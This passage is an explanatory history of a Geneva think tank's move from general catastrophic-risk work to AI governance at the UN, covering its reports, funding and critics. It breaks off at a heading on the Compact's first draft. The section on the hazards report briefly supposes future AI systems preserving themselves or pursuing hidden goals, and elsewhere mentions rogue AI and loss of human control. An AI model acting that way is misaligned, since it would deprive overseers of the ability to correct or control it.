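# The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance's shift to AI governance

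## The institute's first programme, 2021–2022: catastrophic risk in general

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a think tank in Geneva that works with diplomats and United Nations officials on risks from powerful technologies. Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer founded it in 2021 to help governments and international organisations deal with global catastrophic risks, which are risks of serious harm on a worldwide scale, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. Artificial intelligence (AI) was a small part of its first programme, but in 2023 the institute narrowed its work to AI. *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile on the digital policy site Digital Watch, gives its current focus as "frontier AI diplomacy", where frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

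Seifert and Stauffer met in 2014 while studying international relations. A year later they founded EA Geneva, a local group of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and time do the most good. Much of the institute's early vocabulary comes from that movement. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Longterm governance means policymaking that takes account of the interests of future generations. The institute is named after Herbert Simon (1916–2001), the economist and political scientist who formalised bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions under cognitive limits.

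Geneva is the UN's main seat in Europe, and almost every government keeps a diplomatic mission there. In *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, Stauffer and Seifert (2021) estimated that more people visit the city for policy events each year than live there (300,000). They had lived in Geneva since 2014 and already had contacts. They thought that many of the worst risks arise between countries or need a coordinated response from them, and so call for multilateral governance, meaning rule-making and cooperation among many states. Few people in their movement were working on this, as other longtermist policy groups worked on national policy, mostly in the United States and Britain.

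### The founding theory of change

A theory of change is the series of steps by which an organisation expects its daily work to achieve its final aim. Stauffer and Seifert began theirs with the final aim, the long-term flourishing of civilisation. Civilisation must survive to flourish, so people must anticipate and reduce global catastrophic risks and build systems that can absorb shocks. They considered policymaking by governments and international organisations the strongest deliberate means of doing this.

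Policymaking would then have to improve in four ways. The stories that societies tell about themselves should include future generations. Institutions should take those generations' interests into account. Policy agendas should cover tail risks (unlikely but extreme events), and the founders wanted the UN's agenda for the years after 2030 to include catastrophic risks other than climate change. Finally, policymakers should make better decisions by using more evidence, coping with uncertainty and urgency, and falling less often into groupthink. The institute chose to work on decision-making, expecting this to build the capacity for the other three. The plan was not specific to one hazard, since a diplomat who learns to reason about unlikely disasters can apply the skill to a pathogen or to a computer system.

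The institute planned three lines of work. Under "policy support", it would train officials and diplomats to make sense of extreme risks and handle information overload. "Field-building" meant bringing international civil servants and researchers with longtermist interests into a Geneva network. "Research" meant studying how long-term policymaking works and testing tools for it. In the first two, the institute would act as an intermediary between people who had knowledge and people who had to act on it. On its EA Funds donation page, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, the institute said that most think tanks supply information, whereas it would help policy networks process that information.

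The founders gave themselves 24 months, until mid-March 2023, after which the governing board would judge whether they had succeeded. They hoped that policymakers would use the training in their work and understand catastrophic risk better, that longtermists would understand international policymaking better, that individuals would make better career plans, and that the institute's research would pass peer review. Aaron Gertler, commenting on the announcement, praised the commitment to a review but found some of these measures of success fuzzy and asked what would happen if the board's verdict was bad. Seifert agreed that they were fuzzy, since the institute had no baselines yet, and said the board had full power to decide whether the institute continued. He quoted one board member, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, who described the board's task as finding out whether the founders "are visionary,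 entirely naïve, or full of cognitive biases".

### The first year

In April 2022 the Simon Institute published *Update on the Simon Institute: Year One*, a review of its first twelve months. Its measures of activity were 18 events with 504 attendees, 14 texts, a database of 270 key contacts and 66 members of its longterm governance network. The institute also tried to estimate what would have happened without it, but called the results educated guesses at best.

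Much of the work concerned biological risks. The institute designed a tabletop exercise on pandemic preparedness, a three-hour simulation in which participants learn how governments and agencies would handle an outbreak of an engineered pathogen. Running it was harder than designing it because diplomats had little time and many would have needed security clearance to take part. In November 2021, member states of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, met in Geneva. The biosecurity group of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute came to observe, and the Simon Institute arranged a dinner for the group with senior diplomats and officials. The dinner cost between $6,000 and $7,000 including staff time, and a longtermist grantmaker in biosecurity said afterwards that they would have paid about $50,000 for it. That figure reflects the dinner's value to the researchers'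 side, and the review has no evidence on whether any delegation thought or acted differently afterwards.

Other projects dealt with risk more generally. With the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the institute ran a two-day online workshop for about 30 people, half of them researchers and half officials who manage risk in international organisations. It also interviewed 28 experts to prepare training on existential risk and decision-making for the UN's High-Level Political Forum in July 2021, but COVID-19 forced it to cancel the planned two-hour workshop, leaving only a talk and an online session. *Policymaking for the Long-term Future*, the institute's first working paper, described four ways in which institutions can fit or fail to fit long-term problems: spatial, temporal, functional and representational. The journal *Futures* rejected it. *Complexity* accepted another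 paper, on computer models of policy change, which the institute did not expect policymakers to use directly.

Money was the main constraint. The founders had said in 2021 that they could use anything from $113,000 to about $2 million that year. They received about CHF 144,000 ($156,000) over the first twelve months. They asked EA Funds, a grantmaker within the effective altruism movement, for about $600,000 across six proposals and received $46,000. The institute said the funders worried about its short record in a kind of policy work that can backfire, especially because its plans were ambitious and public. One of the funds chose to pay for a minimal version of the institute and gather evidence until March 2022, and the founders agreed, as a condition, not to seek any other grant above CHF 100,000 before then. In April 2022 Seifert was the only full-time staff member, with a salary guaranteed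 until June. Stauffer worked there at most 60 per cent of full time, alongside a job at the University of Geneva.

### Three early choices

The institute stated three limits on its work in this period. Each came with a reason, and none was meant to be permanent.

The Simon Institute wrote in the update that it focused "on general risk governance instead of specific threats", and gave transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of an industrial revolution) and engineered pathogens as examples of specific threats. It argued that the general approach suited international discourse better and kept it from being "branded as too partisan". Some UN bodies discuss the world in terms of security and others in terms of development or human rights, and a group focused on one danger would have had trouble in most of them. The institute made an exception for bringing researchers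 to a particular audience, when it would work in specialist networks, as it had around the Biological Weapons Convention. In practice, this exception benefited work on biology. No entry in the update's list of first-year outputs names AI as its subject.

AI does appear in the institute's budget, which described three levels of funding. With about CHF 600,000, the two founders could work full-time for two years, and with about CHF 4 million they could build a team for UN work until 2025. Only the top level, about CHF 8 million, included experts for dedicated teams on particular causes, and the two causes named were biosecurity and AI governance. In April 2022 the founders could therefore already picture specialising in AI, but as an addition to the general programme and only if they had plenty of money.

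The institute made no policy recommendations of its own. Stauffer and Seifert had ruled out recommendations and advocacy campaigns "in the foreseeable future", and a year later the institute repeated that it offered policy ideas only jointly with experts on the subject. One reason was that a bad or badly framed proposal could put off allies and be hard to take back. The founders also thought that longtermists had few robust proposals to offer, especially at the international level, and that it made sense to build contacts and trust until well-vetted ones existed.

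Under the founding post, a commenter, MichaelA, pointed out that quiet, targeted advocacy with a few policymakers was a middle way between public campaigning and merely building capacity. Seifert answered that the institute would do some of this, but for now would keep to the general message that the long-term future and catastrophic threats get too little attention. More specific advice would probably come "with increasing experience and clout". MichaelA also suggested that the problems might be too urgent for a slow approach. Seifert sympathised, but thought it risky to hurry while no policy designs were ready for adoption, and he thought most of the institute's potential impact lay 5 to 20 years ahead.

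The institute did not plan to build up in-house research, although research was one of its three founding lines of work and it had just spent a year writing papers. In the update, it treated those papers mainly as a way to document the founders' thinking and earn academic credibility. It believed its advantage lay in getting policymakers and academics to talk to each other, and time spent on research left less time for that. The institute said it would change this plan if two conditions were both met: donations came to more than twice the amount it thought it could use, which it put at about $4 million until 2025, and it found a highly qualified person to lead the research.

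### Our Common Agenda as an opening

In 2021, the founders wrote about windows of opportunity, limited periods when a policy process is open to new ideas, and argued that only people with established networks can use them. Within six months, they believed they had found such a window.

In September 2020, world leaders marking the UN's 75th anniversary called for a report on how the organisation should respond to current and future challenges, according to Devex, a news outlet on international development. Secretary-General António Guterres published the report a year later as *Our Common Agenda*. Its proposals for international cooperation included a Summit of the Future, at which member states would agree on shared long-term aims, and a Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology and AI. The summit was first planned for September 2023 but took place in September 2024, and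 member states adopted the compact that same month.

The report's language caught longtermists' attention. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, finm and ab (2021) wrote in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* that the report openly discussed "existential risk", "long-termism" and future generations, and that the UN's interest was unexpectedly strong. According to the Simon Institute, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and staff from two research and advocacy groups had helped introduce these concepts through personal contacts in the Secretary-General's office, which then asked the institute to contribute as well.

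In April 2022, the institute counted 17 of the report's 69 proposals as bearing directly on longtermist goals. In July, the institute's *SI OCA Plan* (2022) put the number at 15 and identified seven as particularly relevant and tractable. The institute planned to devote only low to medium resources to one of the seven, the Global Digital Compact, and more to an advisory board on multilateralism and a planned UN report on global risks.

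The plan called the opportunity "unprecedented". Member states had paid little attention to a 2013 report on the needs of future generations by Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon. This time the General Assembly had let the Secretary-General go ahead, he seemed unusually willing to spend money and staff on the proposals, and a run of crises had made governments readier for reform. New institutions and regular reports tend to persist, so success would have lasting effects, but so could failure, if the idea of existential risk became diluted or stigmatised in the process. The institute also saw obstacles: UN agencies would have to go along with proposals that might create rivals to them, states would have to pay, and no country had yet come forward as a champion. Outside the movement, the Stimson Center's *Three New Frameworks for Collective Action in an Age of Uncertainty* also described the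 summit as a "once-in-a-generation opportunity".

### Sempere's objection

Our Common Agenda was therefore a good opening for someone who wanted to influence the UN, but this doesn't show how much influencing the UN achieves. Nuño Sempere, a member of the effective altruism community, raised this question in comments under the update, using an account he had created for "perhaps-flawed frank criticism". Sempere first asked whether Seifert wanted such a comment, and Seifert said yes.

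Sempere doubted that the UN mattered much. The United States and Russia had negotiated New START, their treaty limiting nuclear weapons, outside the UN, and the Biological Weapons Convention's very low budget worsened his view of the UN's competence. He had once tried, without success, to find out how governments had chosen the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and how much the goals had changed things such as American aid spending. He wanted an explicit account of how much $4 million for the institute would improve Our Common Agenda, and how much money or action the agenda would then influence. He sketched a crude model of how the institute might affect foreign aid through the agenda and the development goals, but said it was probably wrong. He also questioned the institute's claim that no single country's actions could secure humanity against any of the key risks,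 suggesting that restraint by the United States, China and perhaps Britain might do much to reduce the risk from AI.

He was not satisfied with the evidence from the first year either. Because the institute mostly worked through collaborations, he could not see what it had added to them. When it reported that international organisations had "stated an interest" in understanding catastrophic risks better, he called this "extremely non-committal". He still thought a grant made sense as a bet with a small chance of a large payoff. When he reread the comment later, he decided that he had set a bar that was "in some sense inhuman" for people running an organisation, though he had not been exactly wrong.

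Seifert thanked Sempere for "very reasonable critiques" and said that he had meant to answer in depth, but that doing so was never the best use of his time. By then the institute had secured about two years of funding and was hiring. He pointed to the institute's blog, which he said was written for a UN audience, and accepted that Sempere might "understandably remain on the fence". He did not estimate the real-world effect of changing a UN agenda.

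## How AI entered the institute's UN work, 2022–2023

In its first year, the institute produced nothing that named AI as its subject. AI gained a leading place in its work through the UN's midterm review of the Sendai Framework, a 2015 agreement between governments on how to reduce disaster risk up to 2030. Governments carried out the review in 2022 and 2023, and the institute wrote a study for it. According to Digital Watch, the institute also spoke about the risks of advanced AI at the review's high-level meeting and at the Global Platform on Disaster Risk Reduction, a UN conference.

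### The study for the Sendai review

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) published *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), a 61-page study with Stauffer as lead author. It was probably public by 17 March 2023, the "last checked" date on its UNDRR web page. The study covers biotechnology and AI together, as major drivers of accelerating change.

In its summary of the argument, UNDRR wrote that technological development is making a global worst-case scenario more likely. The risks of new technologies used to be small compared with their benefits, but they no longer are. Technologies have side effects, cause accidents and attract misuse, and they now change so fast that the institutions meant to manage these risks struggle to keep up.

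To show why the subject mattered to officials who mostly plan for floods and earthquakes, the study argued that existential risk and technological hazards fall within the scope of the Sendai Framework. The framework covers rare disasters as well as frequent ones, and man-made hazards as well as natural ones. A global catastrophe caused by a new technology is therefore an extreme case of the risks governments had already agreed to reduce, and they could start work on it without a new treaty. However, this mandate doesn't give disaster agencies the means to influence how companies train AI models.

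Stauffer presented the study on 4 May 2023 at an online workshop of Integrated Research on Disaster Risk (IRDR), an international research programme. The workshop had 108 attendees from 52 countries. According to IRDR's summary, *New Technology vs Disaster Risk Reduction* (2023), he argued that societies act and coordinate based on knowledge, which they produce and exchange through language. He said that AI may change how people use knowledge and how information spreads, and that without adequate governance this could escalate into an existential risk. His argument did not assume an AI system with goals of its own.

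Stauffer said that regulation develops more slowly than data about risks and much more slowly than technology. Governments that wait for evidence of harm will therefore act late, and he called this reactive governance the "core vulnerability". He proposed three improvements to how governments implement the Sendai Framework, with particular emphasis on technological hazards. That emphasis applies to biotechnology as much as to AI.

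### The future-proofing workshops

The institute also held three workshops within about six months on "future-proofing" the UN, which roughly means preparing its institutions for developments that nobody can yet predict. The workshops were meant to support Our Common Agenda. Academics, national delegates, companies, international civil servants and civil society groups took part.

Digital Watch describes a January 2023 workshop, *Future-proofing the Multilateral System*, that was probably one of the three. Participants discussed how to use forecasting techniques in work on the Sustainable Development Goals, how to manage risks from technologies such as biotechnology and AI, and how technical standards could bring countries' rules closer together. AI was only part of one of these three topics, but the institute reported that the workshops had identified AI governance as an important focus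 for the Global Digital Compact. In July 2022, the institute had intended to put only low to medium resources into the Compact.

The institute did not report who at the workshops argued for AI or which other subjects participants considered. So it is hard to tell whether the participants persuaded the institute or the institute, as host, had steered the discussion toward AI.

The institute's future-proofing work still covered more than AI. In April 2023 it published the FAIR Framework, a general method for this work. In September it organised a foresight workshop on frontier technologies with the UN Futures Lab Network.

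### The submission to the Global Digital Compact

The office of the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy was collecting written contributions to the Global Digital Compact. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance's *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* is undated, but the institute must have finished it after 31 January 2023, because it first analysed the contributions other organisations had made by that day. The paper was the first of these texts to deal only with AI, and it departed from the institute's early rule against making its own policy recommendations.

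The institute chose a topic that it thought was important and that others had left out. It considered AI regulation a vast subject on which the UN had already received many strong submissions, and it wanted its own to be "maximally complementary". After consulting its partners, it settled on foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. It gave the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. The institute did not say how many submissions it had read or how many mentioned foundation models, so readers can't check how large the gap was.

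The institute described AI systems as "grown" through human feedback more than designed. It said that the systems gain abilities when developers use more computing power, but that nobody can predict which abilities, and that even the engineers do not know how a model reaches its conclusions. It called the inability to align such systems robustly with human values the "alignment problem". It thought that reliable alignment would require more investment in interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model.

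This account simplified some points for diplomats. Human feedback shapes a model late in its training, after it has learned most of its abilities from huge amounts of text. Interpretability is one of several approaches to alignment. Researchers can train and test a model's behaviour without understanding its internal workings, though they have less assurance about how it will act in new situations.

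#### Four principles

The institute first asked the Compact to emphasise that different AI problems have common causes and solutions. It listed bias, surveillance, misinformation, privacy violations and inequality as present risks. Experts feared that AI could also undermine human control over critical infrastructure and manipulate people psychologically if developers kept scaling up their models. The institute traced all of these risks to a lack of accountability in development and a lack of interpretability tools. This argument was useful in diplomacy, because delegations worried about discrimination and researchers worried about losing control of AI could support the same measures. But it goes too far as an explanation of the harms, since a government could use a system it understood perfectly well to spy on its citizens.

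The second principle was to balance expertise with democratic input. Companies and universities had almost all the technical knowledge of AI, and the UN had too little of its own. But AI would affect everyone, so the institute wanted citizens to have a legitimate say as well.

Accountability for foundation models came third. For at least a decade, a few large corporations had done the most advanced work, and individual countries found them hard to regulate. Because nobody could see how the models reached their outputs, it was also hard to establish who was liable for harm.

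The fourth principle, risk-informed development, shares its vocabulary with the Sendai study. The institute argued that aligned AI could greatly advance human development, and that development could in turn reduce some of the harms of technology. It pointed to a UN Development Programme framework and to work at Oxford on differential technological development, the idea of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

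#### Four recommendations

To build expertise at the UN, the institute proposed scholarships for experts from low- and middle-income countries to visit leading AI centres such as Beijing, San Francisco and London. It also suggested that the planned UN Futures Lab could hire forecasters to study AI's opportunities and harms, as the research group Epoch was doing, and that citizens' assemblies could supplement a UN board on AI.

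The second recommendation was to coordinate AI auditing internationally. Independent auditors would examine advanced systems, and a multilateral forum would bring the auditing organisations together. The model was the International Atomic Energy Agency's Regulatory Cooperation Forum, where nuclear regulators share experience. Auditing was growing quickly, but mostly in the United States and Britain. The institute called audits a "win-win" because companies were eager to prove themselves trustworthy before releasing a system. That may be true of voluntary audits, but companies have less reason to welcome an audit that could delay a release.

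Third, governments and companies should publish reports of AI incidents and use compatible reporting standards. The institute cited the European Union's planned AI database as an example and asked for special attention to poorer countries, where incidents often go unreported. It also suggested that human rights bodies take up whistleblowing rights for people who work on advanced AI.

The last recommendation was for compatible safety standards, developed through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Countries could keep different values and rules as long as their standards worked together, which would help prevent a race to the bottom. Companies could contribute ideas, and the institute gave the example of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. The institute inaccurately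 described it as "a set of hard-coded rules".

The institute had done some preparation for most of these proposals. It had brought AI safety experts to Geneva to discuss how short-term and long-term risks overlap, interviewed members of standards bodies, held a workshop with the UN Development Programme and consulted the Futures Lab about its design. It had also discussed incident sharing with a Swiss think tank.

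Although the first principle called for interpretability tools, none of the four recommendations asked governments to fund research on them. The measures concerned knowledge, coordination and voluntary standards, and included no licence or binding limit on developers. The institute also left out the terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", which had been central to its work until then. It gave no reason, but may have thought them unsuitable for a negotiation about digital policy.

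### Hazards with Escalation Potential

The institute's next major UN publication was about risk in general. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked which known hazards could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. The report was published on 14 September 2023, the year the institute narrowed its focus to AI, but work on it had begun by 9 September 2022, when the first expert consultation took place. Stauffer and Seifert wrote it with colleagues from UNDRR, the International Science Council, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and University College London. The institute paid for the literature review and the survey.

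The report counts an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population or changes humanity's future course, but leaves recovery possible. By comparison, COVID-19 had killed about 0.1 per cent. The report acknowledges that the 10 per cent threshold is arbitrary, and some researchers prefer 25 per cent.

The team started from a list of 302 hazards, ranging from floods to pesticides, that UNDRR and the International Science Council had already defined. It reviewed the literature on catastrophic risk and surveyed experts from groups linked to UNDRR, using 254 of the responses. It also held two online consultations, one before the survey and one after it, on 17 March 2023. Two of the report's authors, Sundaram and Mani, prepared a literature review to inform it and published a version in May 2025 as *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*. They found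 that authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8 per cent of the published literature.

Survey respondents judged whether a hazard could escalate. The team then calculated the share who said yes, leaving out hazards with fewer than five responses. All 26 people who judged international armed conflict said that it could escalate, giving it 100 per cent agreement. Flash floods had more supporters, 38, but 39 people disagreed, so the figure was 49 per cent. The ten hazards with the highest agreement were:

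| Type | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Geological | Gases and fine particles from large volcanic eruptions |
| Biological | Pandemics; harmful algal blooms; microbes that resist drugs |
| Technological | Nuclear weapons and the nuclear winter they could cause; substances that emit harmful radiation; breakdowns of infrastructure; hazards of internet-connected devices |
| Social | Armed conflict between states; environmental damage from conflict |

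This method measures agreement among the people who answered about a hazard, not how likely or deadly the hazard is. A few unanimous answers could put a hazard ahead of one that many more experts feared. Harmful algal blooms appear on the same list as nuclear winter, which by the report's estimate could starve up to 5 billion people. Stauffer and colleagues did not rank the ten hazards.

AI could not appear among the ten because it was not on the original list of 302. Respondents pointed out that AI and climate change were missing, and the report treats both as processes that can create or worsen other hazards. The report's emphasis on AI is therefore based on these comments and the literature, without an agreement score like the one for armed conflict.

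The section on AI describes several ways this could happen. States and other groups could use AI for autonomous weapons, propaganda and cyberattacks. Automated decisions could escalate a political crisis or miss the start of a pandemic, and misuse of AI in biological research could produce deadlier pathogens. Stauffer and colleagues also called AI an existential risk "in and of itself". Future systems might improve or try to preserve themselves in pursuit of goals that people could not see, and a system might fail to follow goals that its creators had expressed imperfectly. This last risk is close to the alignment problem in the Compact submission.

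Most of the report, however, is about what dangerous hazards have in common. It lists ten characteristics and matches each with a weakness in governance and a past disaster. Hazards that grow exponentially overwhelm preparations, as Ebola did in West Africa from 2014 to 2016. Technological hazards develop faster than the rules for them, and the report's example is the 2011 controversy over laboratory-made strains of bird flu. AI is the example for only one characteristic, uncertainty and complexity.

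The report ends with eight implications for research and governance, none of which mentions AI by name. Stauffer and colleagues wanted governments to give more attention to hazards that can escalate, even if other events are more frequent, and to look for "circuit-breaker" actions that could stop a disaster from growing. They thought central parts of government should probably handle the largest risks, to avoid overburdening emergency authorities. The institute had made much the same case for general risk governance in 2022.

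The founders continued to speak and write about several risks at once until late 2023. Stauffer spoke at the first of UNDRR's two discussions about the hazards report, held on 13 and 20 November (*Global Risk Dialogue*, 2023). On 17 November the European Leadership Network published *Existential threats beyond the bomb* (Seifert, Iftekhar and Duforest, 2023), a commentary that Seifert wrote with a pandemic researcher and a disarmament consultant. It drew lessons from nuclear weapons for biotechnology and AI. It went further than the Compact submission, proposing legal liability for developers and an international licensing regime for innovations that seemed too risky for open experimentation. Its main example was a benchtop machine for making DNA, which AI tools and robots could make easier to misuse.

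## The 2023 decision and the reasons for it

The institute had either just narrowed its focus to AI or was about to when Seifert's commentary appeared in November 2023. Digital Watch says the institute made the change in 2023, without naming a month, because it recognised AI "as one of the most consequential technologies of our time". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the institute has almost the same sentence, so the wording is probably the institute's own.

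This public explanation is brief, whereas Seifert and Stauffer's 2021 announcement of the institute included a whole section on their key decisions and the assumptions behind them. The sentence about AI does not explain why AI should take priority over engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons, or why the institute narrowed its work in 2023 rather than a year earlier.

The governing board was due to judge the institute's first two years in mid-March 2023. The institute didn't mention the board's verdict when it publicly explained the shift to AI governance, so any link between the two is a guess. In April 2022, the institute expected to work on existential risk until at least 2025. It also planned to publish an evaluation and reconsider its medium-term plans after the Summit of the Future, then scheduled for September 2023. Governments later postponed the summit by a year, and the institute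 changed its focus without waiting for it.

### The pace of AI

The institute's other statements support a more specific reason, that AI was advancing faster than policymakers could follow. According to Digital Watch, the institute aims to help them keep up by turning the latest science into concrete policy advice. Its concerns range from misinformation and bias, which AI already causes, to rogue AI systems and a loss of human control. In its submission to the Global Digital Compact, the institute had already warned that nobody could predict the abilities of larger models and that the UN lacked technical expertise.

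Many people at the UN came to share this sense of urgency. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, which brings together the heads of UN organisations, wrote in its *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024) that the subject had gained importance "especially since late 2022". The board attributed this to the rapid spread of generative AI and to many world leaders voicing concerns about existential risks from AI.

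The fast pace of AI development is a better reason to worry about AI than to work on it at the UN. Guterres proposed the Compact in September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and member states adopted it three years after he proposed it. Anyone who thinks technology outruns policy needs another reason to work on such slow agreements. Training diplomats is a partial answer, since a well-informed official can respond to a new model without waiting for a new agreement. Pace is also not a reason to choose AI over other technologies, because the institute had made the same argument about biotechnology in its study for the Sendai review.

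### The UN calendar

Timing may explain more of the decision. The UN was starting processes on AI when the institute had contacts there, and the founders had argued since 2021 that people with established networks are better able to use windows of opportunity.

The Compact was the earliest of these openings. Governments were originally due to agree on it at a summit in September 2023, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre in Cambridge. In September 2022 the General Assembly passed a resolution moving the summit to 2024, and Guterres used the new date in his UN policy brief, *A Global Digital Compact*. The UN kept collecting written contributions through April 2023, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data. The Royal Society (2023), Britain's national academy of sciences, sent its response that month. The institute's undated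 submission was therefore probably sent between 31 January and the end of April.

The postponement gave the institute another year to brief diplomats before governments settled the text. Personal contacts also became more valuable as the formal consultation ended, because an organisation that knew delegates could reach them in other ways. On 29 June 2023 Global Partners Digital (2023), a human rights organisation, complained that outside groups had been able to take part only through the written consultation and a series of thematic sessions, and that the UN had given no indication of how they would be involved from then on.

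Another opportunity to work on AI governance came from the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, a group advising the UN Secretary-General. The institute had planned in 2022 to brief the board on existential risk. In its April 2023 report, the board called for a multilateral agreement on a global architecture for AI. UNU-CPR, the policy research centre of the United Nations University, took up this recommendation at a workshop in July. It is not known whether the institute had any part in the recommendation.

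Other well-known events of 2023 came too late to explain a decision taken early in the year. In May, the G7 committed to pushing for a global technical standard on AI. Guterres convened his 39-member High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October, and Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in November. But the institute could have anticipated the advisory body, which Guterres first proposed in 2020, according to the body's own report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, a UNU-CPR paper, cites a UN web page about the body that was online by 17 September 2023.

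If the institute decided in the autumn, all of these events except the November summit could easily have influenced the decision. But the submission, which dealt only with AI, suggests that the change was under way by April. The hazards report of September and the commentary of November covered several risks, which suggests a later change, though the institute had begun the report in 2022 and may just have been finishing it.

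Pandemic policy also offered an opening. Governments were negotiating a pandemic agreement at the World Health Organization, which is also in Geneva, and the institute had contacts in biosecurity. It may have expected to add more on AI, because the UN had no specialised agency for AI comparable to the World Health Organization. This is an inference, though it would fit the institute's complaint about missing expertise.

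### Did the 2022 reasons still hold?

In April 2022, the institute kept its focus on general risk governance because this suited international discussion and looked less partisan. It planned to create specialist teams only if it received much more money. Its explanation for narrowing its focus to AI in 2023 doesn't address these points, so readers can only infer whether they still held.

The argument about international discussion had probably weakened most. By April 2022 the institute was finding general risk hard to explain. Many officials understood the probabilities of extreme events even less than it had expected, and they were hard to persuade to focus on unlikely disasters when so many current events seemed dangerous. Talk of existential risk also put off people who wanted to discuss progress. The institute had found that shared experiences such as COVID-19 made these conversations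 easier. ChatGPT may have done the same for AI, since diplomats could try it themselves.

The worry about looking partisan came partly from the different concerns of UN bodies, but by 2023 AI was part of discussions of security, development and human rights. While preparing its submission, the institute talked about AI with human rights organisations in Geneva and with a staff member from the UN's humanitarian office. An AI specialist could therefore find an audience in many parts of the UN. The institute might still look partisan within AI policy, where people disagree about how much attention extreme risks deserve.

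The institute did not meet the financial condition, since its two largest known grants by July 2022 totalled about $1.2 million, far below the top level of its budget. But replacing the general programme with AI work costs far less than adding specialist teams to it, and a staff too small to cover two specialisms has a reason to choose one.

The founders had also become more willing to make policy recommendations, as they did in the Compact submission. Negotiators would have had little use for a specialist institute with nothing to propose.

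### Money as a rival explanation

The institute may also have followed its funders. Much of its money came from people connected with effective altruism, and interest within that movement was shifting toward AI in 2022 and 2023.

The grants of 2022 are evidence against this. The Effective Altruism Forum's July 2022 entry on the institute lists $820,000 from the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and more than $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Together, these grants were almost eight times the institute's first-year income. The entry still described the institute's purpose as helping policy networks reduce global catastrophic risks, with no mention of AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had earlier rejected an application for network-building without comment, so the institute's standing with funders had improved while its programme was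 still general.

FTX then went bankrupt in November 2022, and the Future Fund shut down. It is unclear how much of the $820,000 the institute had received by then, or whether it had to return any, but it could no longer hope for a second grant from its largest known funder. It narrowed its focus the following year. A need to appeal to the remaining funders, several of whom prioritized AI, is a plausible motive, though the only evidence for it is the order of events.

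The institute received $364,000 for general support from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round. In a rough classification by topic, about $15 million of the round's $21 million went to recipients listed under AI alone and $0.6 million to those under biosecurity. The institute is listed under both AI and policy on global catastrophic risks. An organisation like this clearly had a financial reason to work on AI by 2024, but the round doesn't show how strong that reason was at the start of 2023.

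The largest known grant came in April 2024, when Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, recommended $1,461,194 over two years under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The institute had already narrowed its focus by then, so the grant shows support for the new direction but can't have caused it. The founders might have anticipated such support, but nothing in the grant announcement indicates that they did.

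Open Philanthropy still described the institute as a think tank that works to mitigate global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, lists the same grant but describes the institute as working on the governance of frontier AI. One of the two may have used a newer text. But Open Philanthropy published the older, broader description under its AI programme, which suggests that the institute did not have to give up its original mission to qualify for the grant.

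### The case against narrowing

A drawback of the shift is that other risks get less attention. Few organisations were connecting researchers on catastrophic risk with diplomats in Geneva, and the institute's early contacts were strongest in biosecurity. Experts surveyed for its hazards report had agreed strongly that pandemics and nuclear weapons could cause a global catastrophe. The best argument for the shift is that those subjects already had established treaties and agencies, so a few more people would make less difference there than on AI. AI could also worsen other hazards, for example by making dangerous biological research easier, and work on AI can reduce some of that danger. This doesn't apply to risks with little connection to AI, such as large volcanic eruptions.

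The institute did not formally abandon its wider purpose. Giving What We Can, a group that encourages effective donations, still describes the institute's mission as mitigating global catastrophic risks and AI as its current work. On the donation site Every.org, the institute's subject is "transformative technologies, with a focus on AI". Such wording would make it easy to return to other technologies, but specialist knowledge and contacts in biosecurity would fade in the meantime.

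Specialising could also have made the institute look like a campaigner for one cause, as it had feared in 2022. It can respond that it acts as a facilitator, which gives delegations with different positions a reason to work with it. *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, a Luma notice for an event in the San Francisco Bay Area, says that diplomats respected the institute for its "neutral facilitation" of processes such as the Compact. This is weak evidence, since the hosts were promoting the event. The institute also makes its own recommendations, which makes neutrality harder to maintain. According to Digital Watch, it supports individual policy actors in private as well, and outsiders can't easily judge how even-handed that help is.

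Depending on one issue is risky for a small organisation, particularly one that works mainly through the UN. Governments could lose interest in AI or make their important decisions about it outside the UN, where they were already doing some of this work in 2023. *The variable geometry of AI governance*, an overview of these efforts, covers the Council of Europe's negotiations on a binding agreement and the British summit. The institute's best answer is that its understanding of AI and its diplomatic contacts would remain useful in other forums, many of which include the same governments. That answer is less convincing when it comes to funding. Funders who support the institute because of AI could leave if their priorities changed, and the collapse of FTX had just shown how suddenly a large funder can disappear.

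## AI programmes and publications, 2024–2026

In 2023, before governments had a text of the Global Digital Compact to discuss, the institute made a submission offering general principles. Governments began exchanging drafts in 2024, and the institute responded to several versions, according to Digital Watch.

### The Compact's first draft

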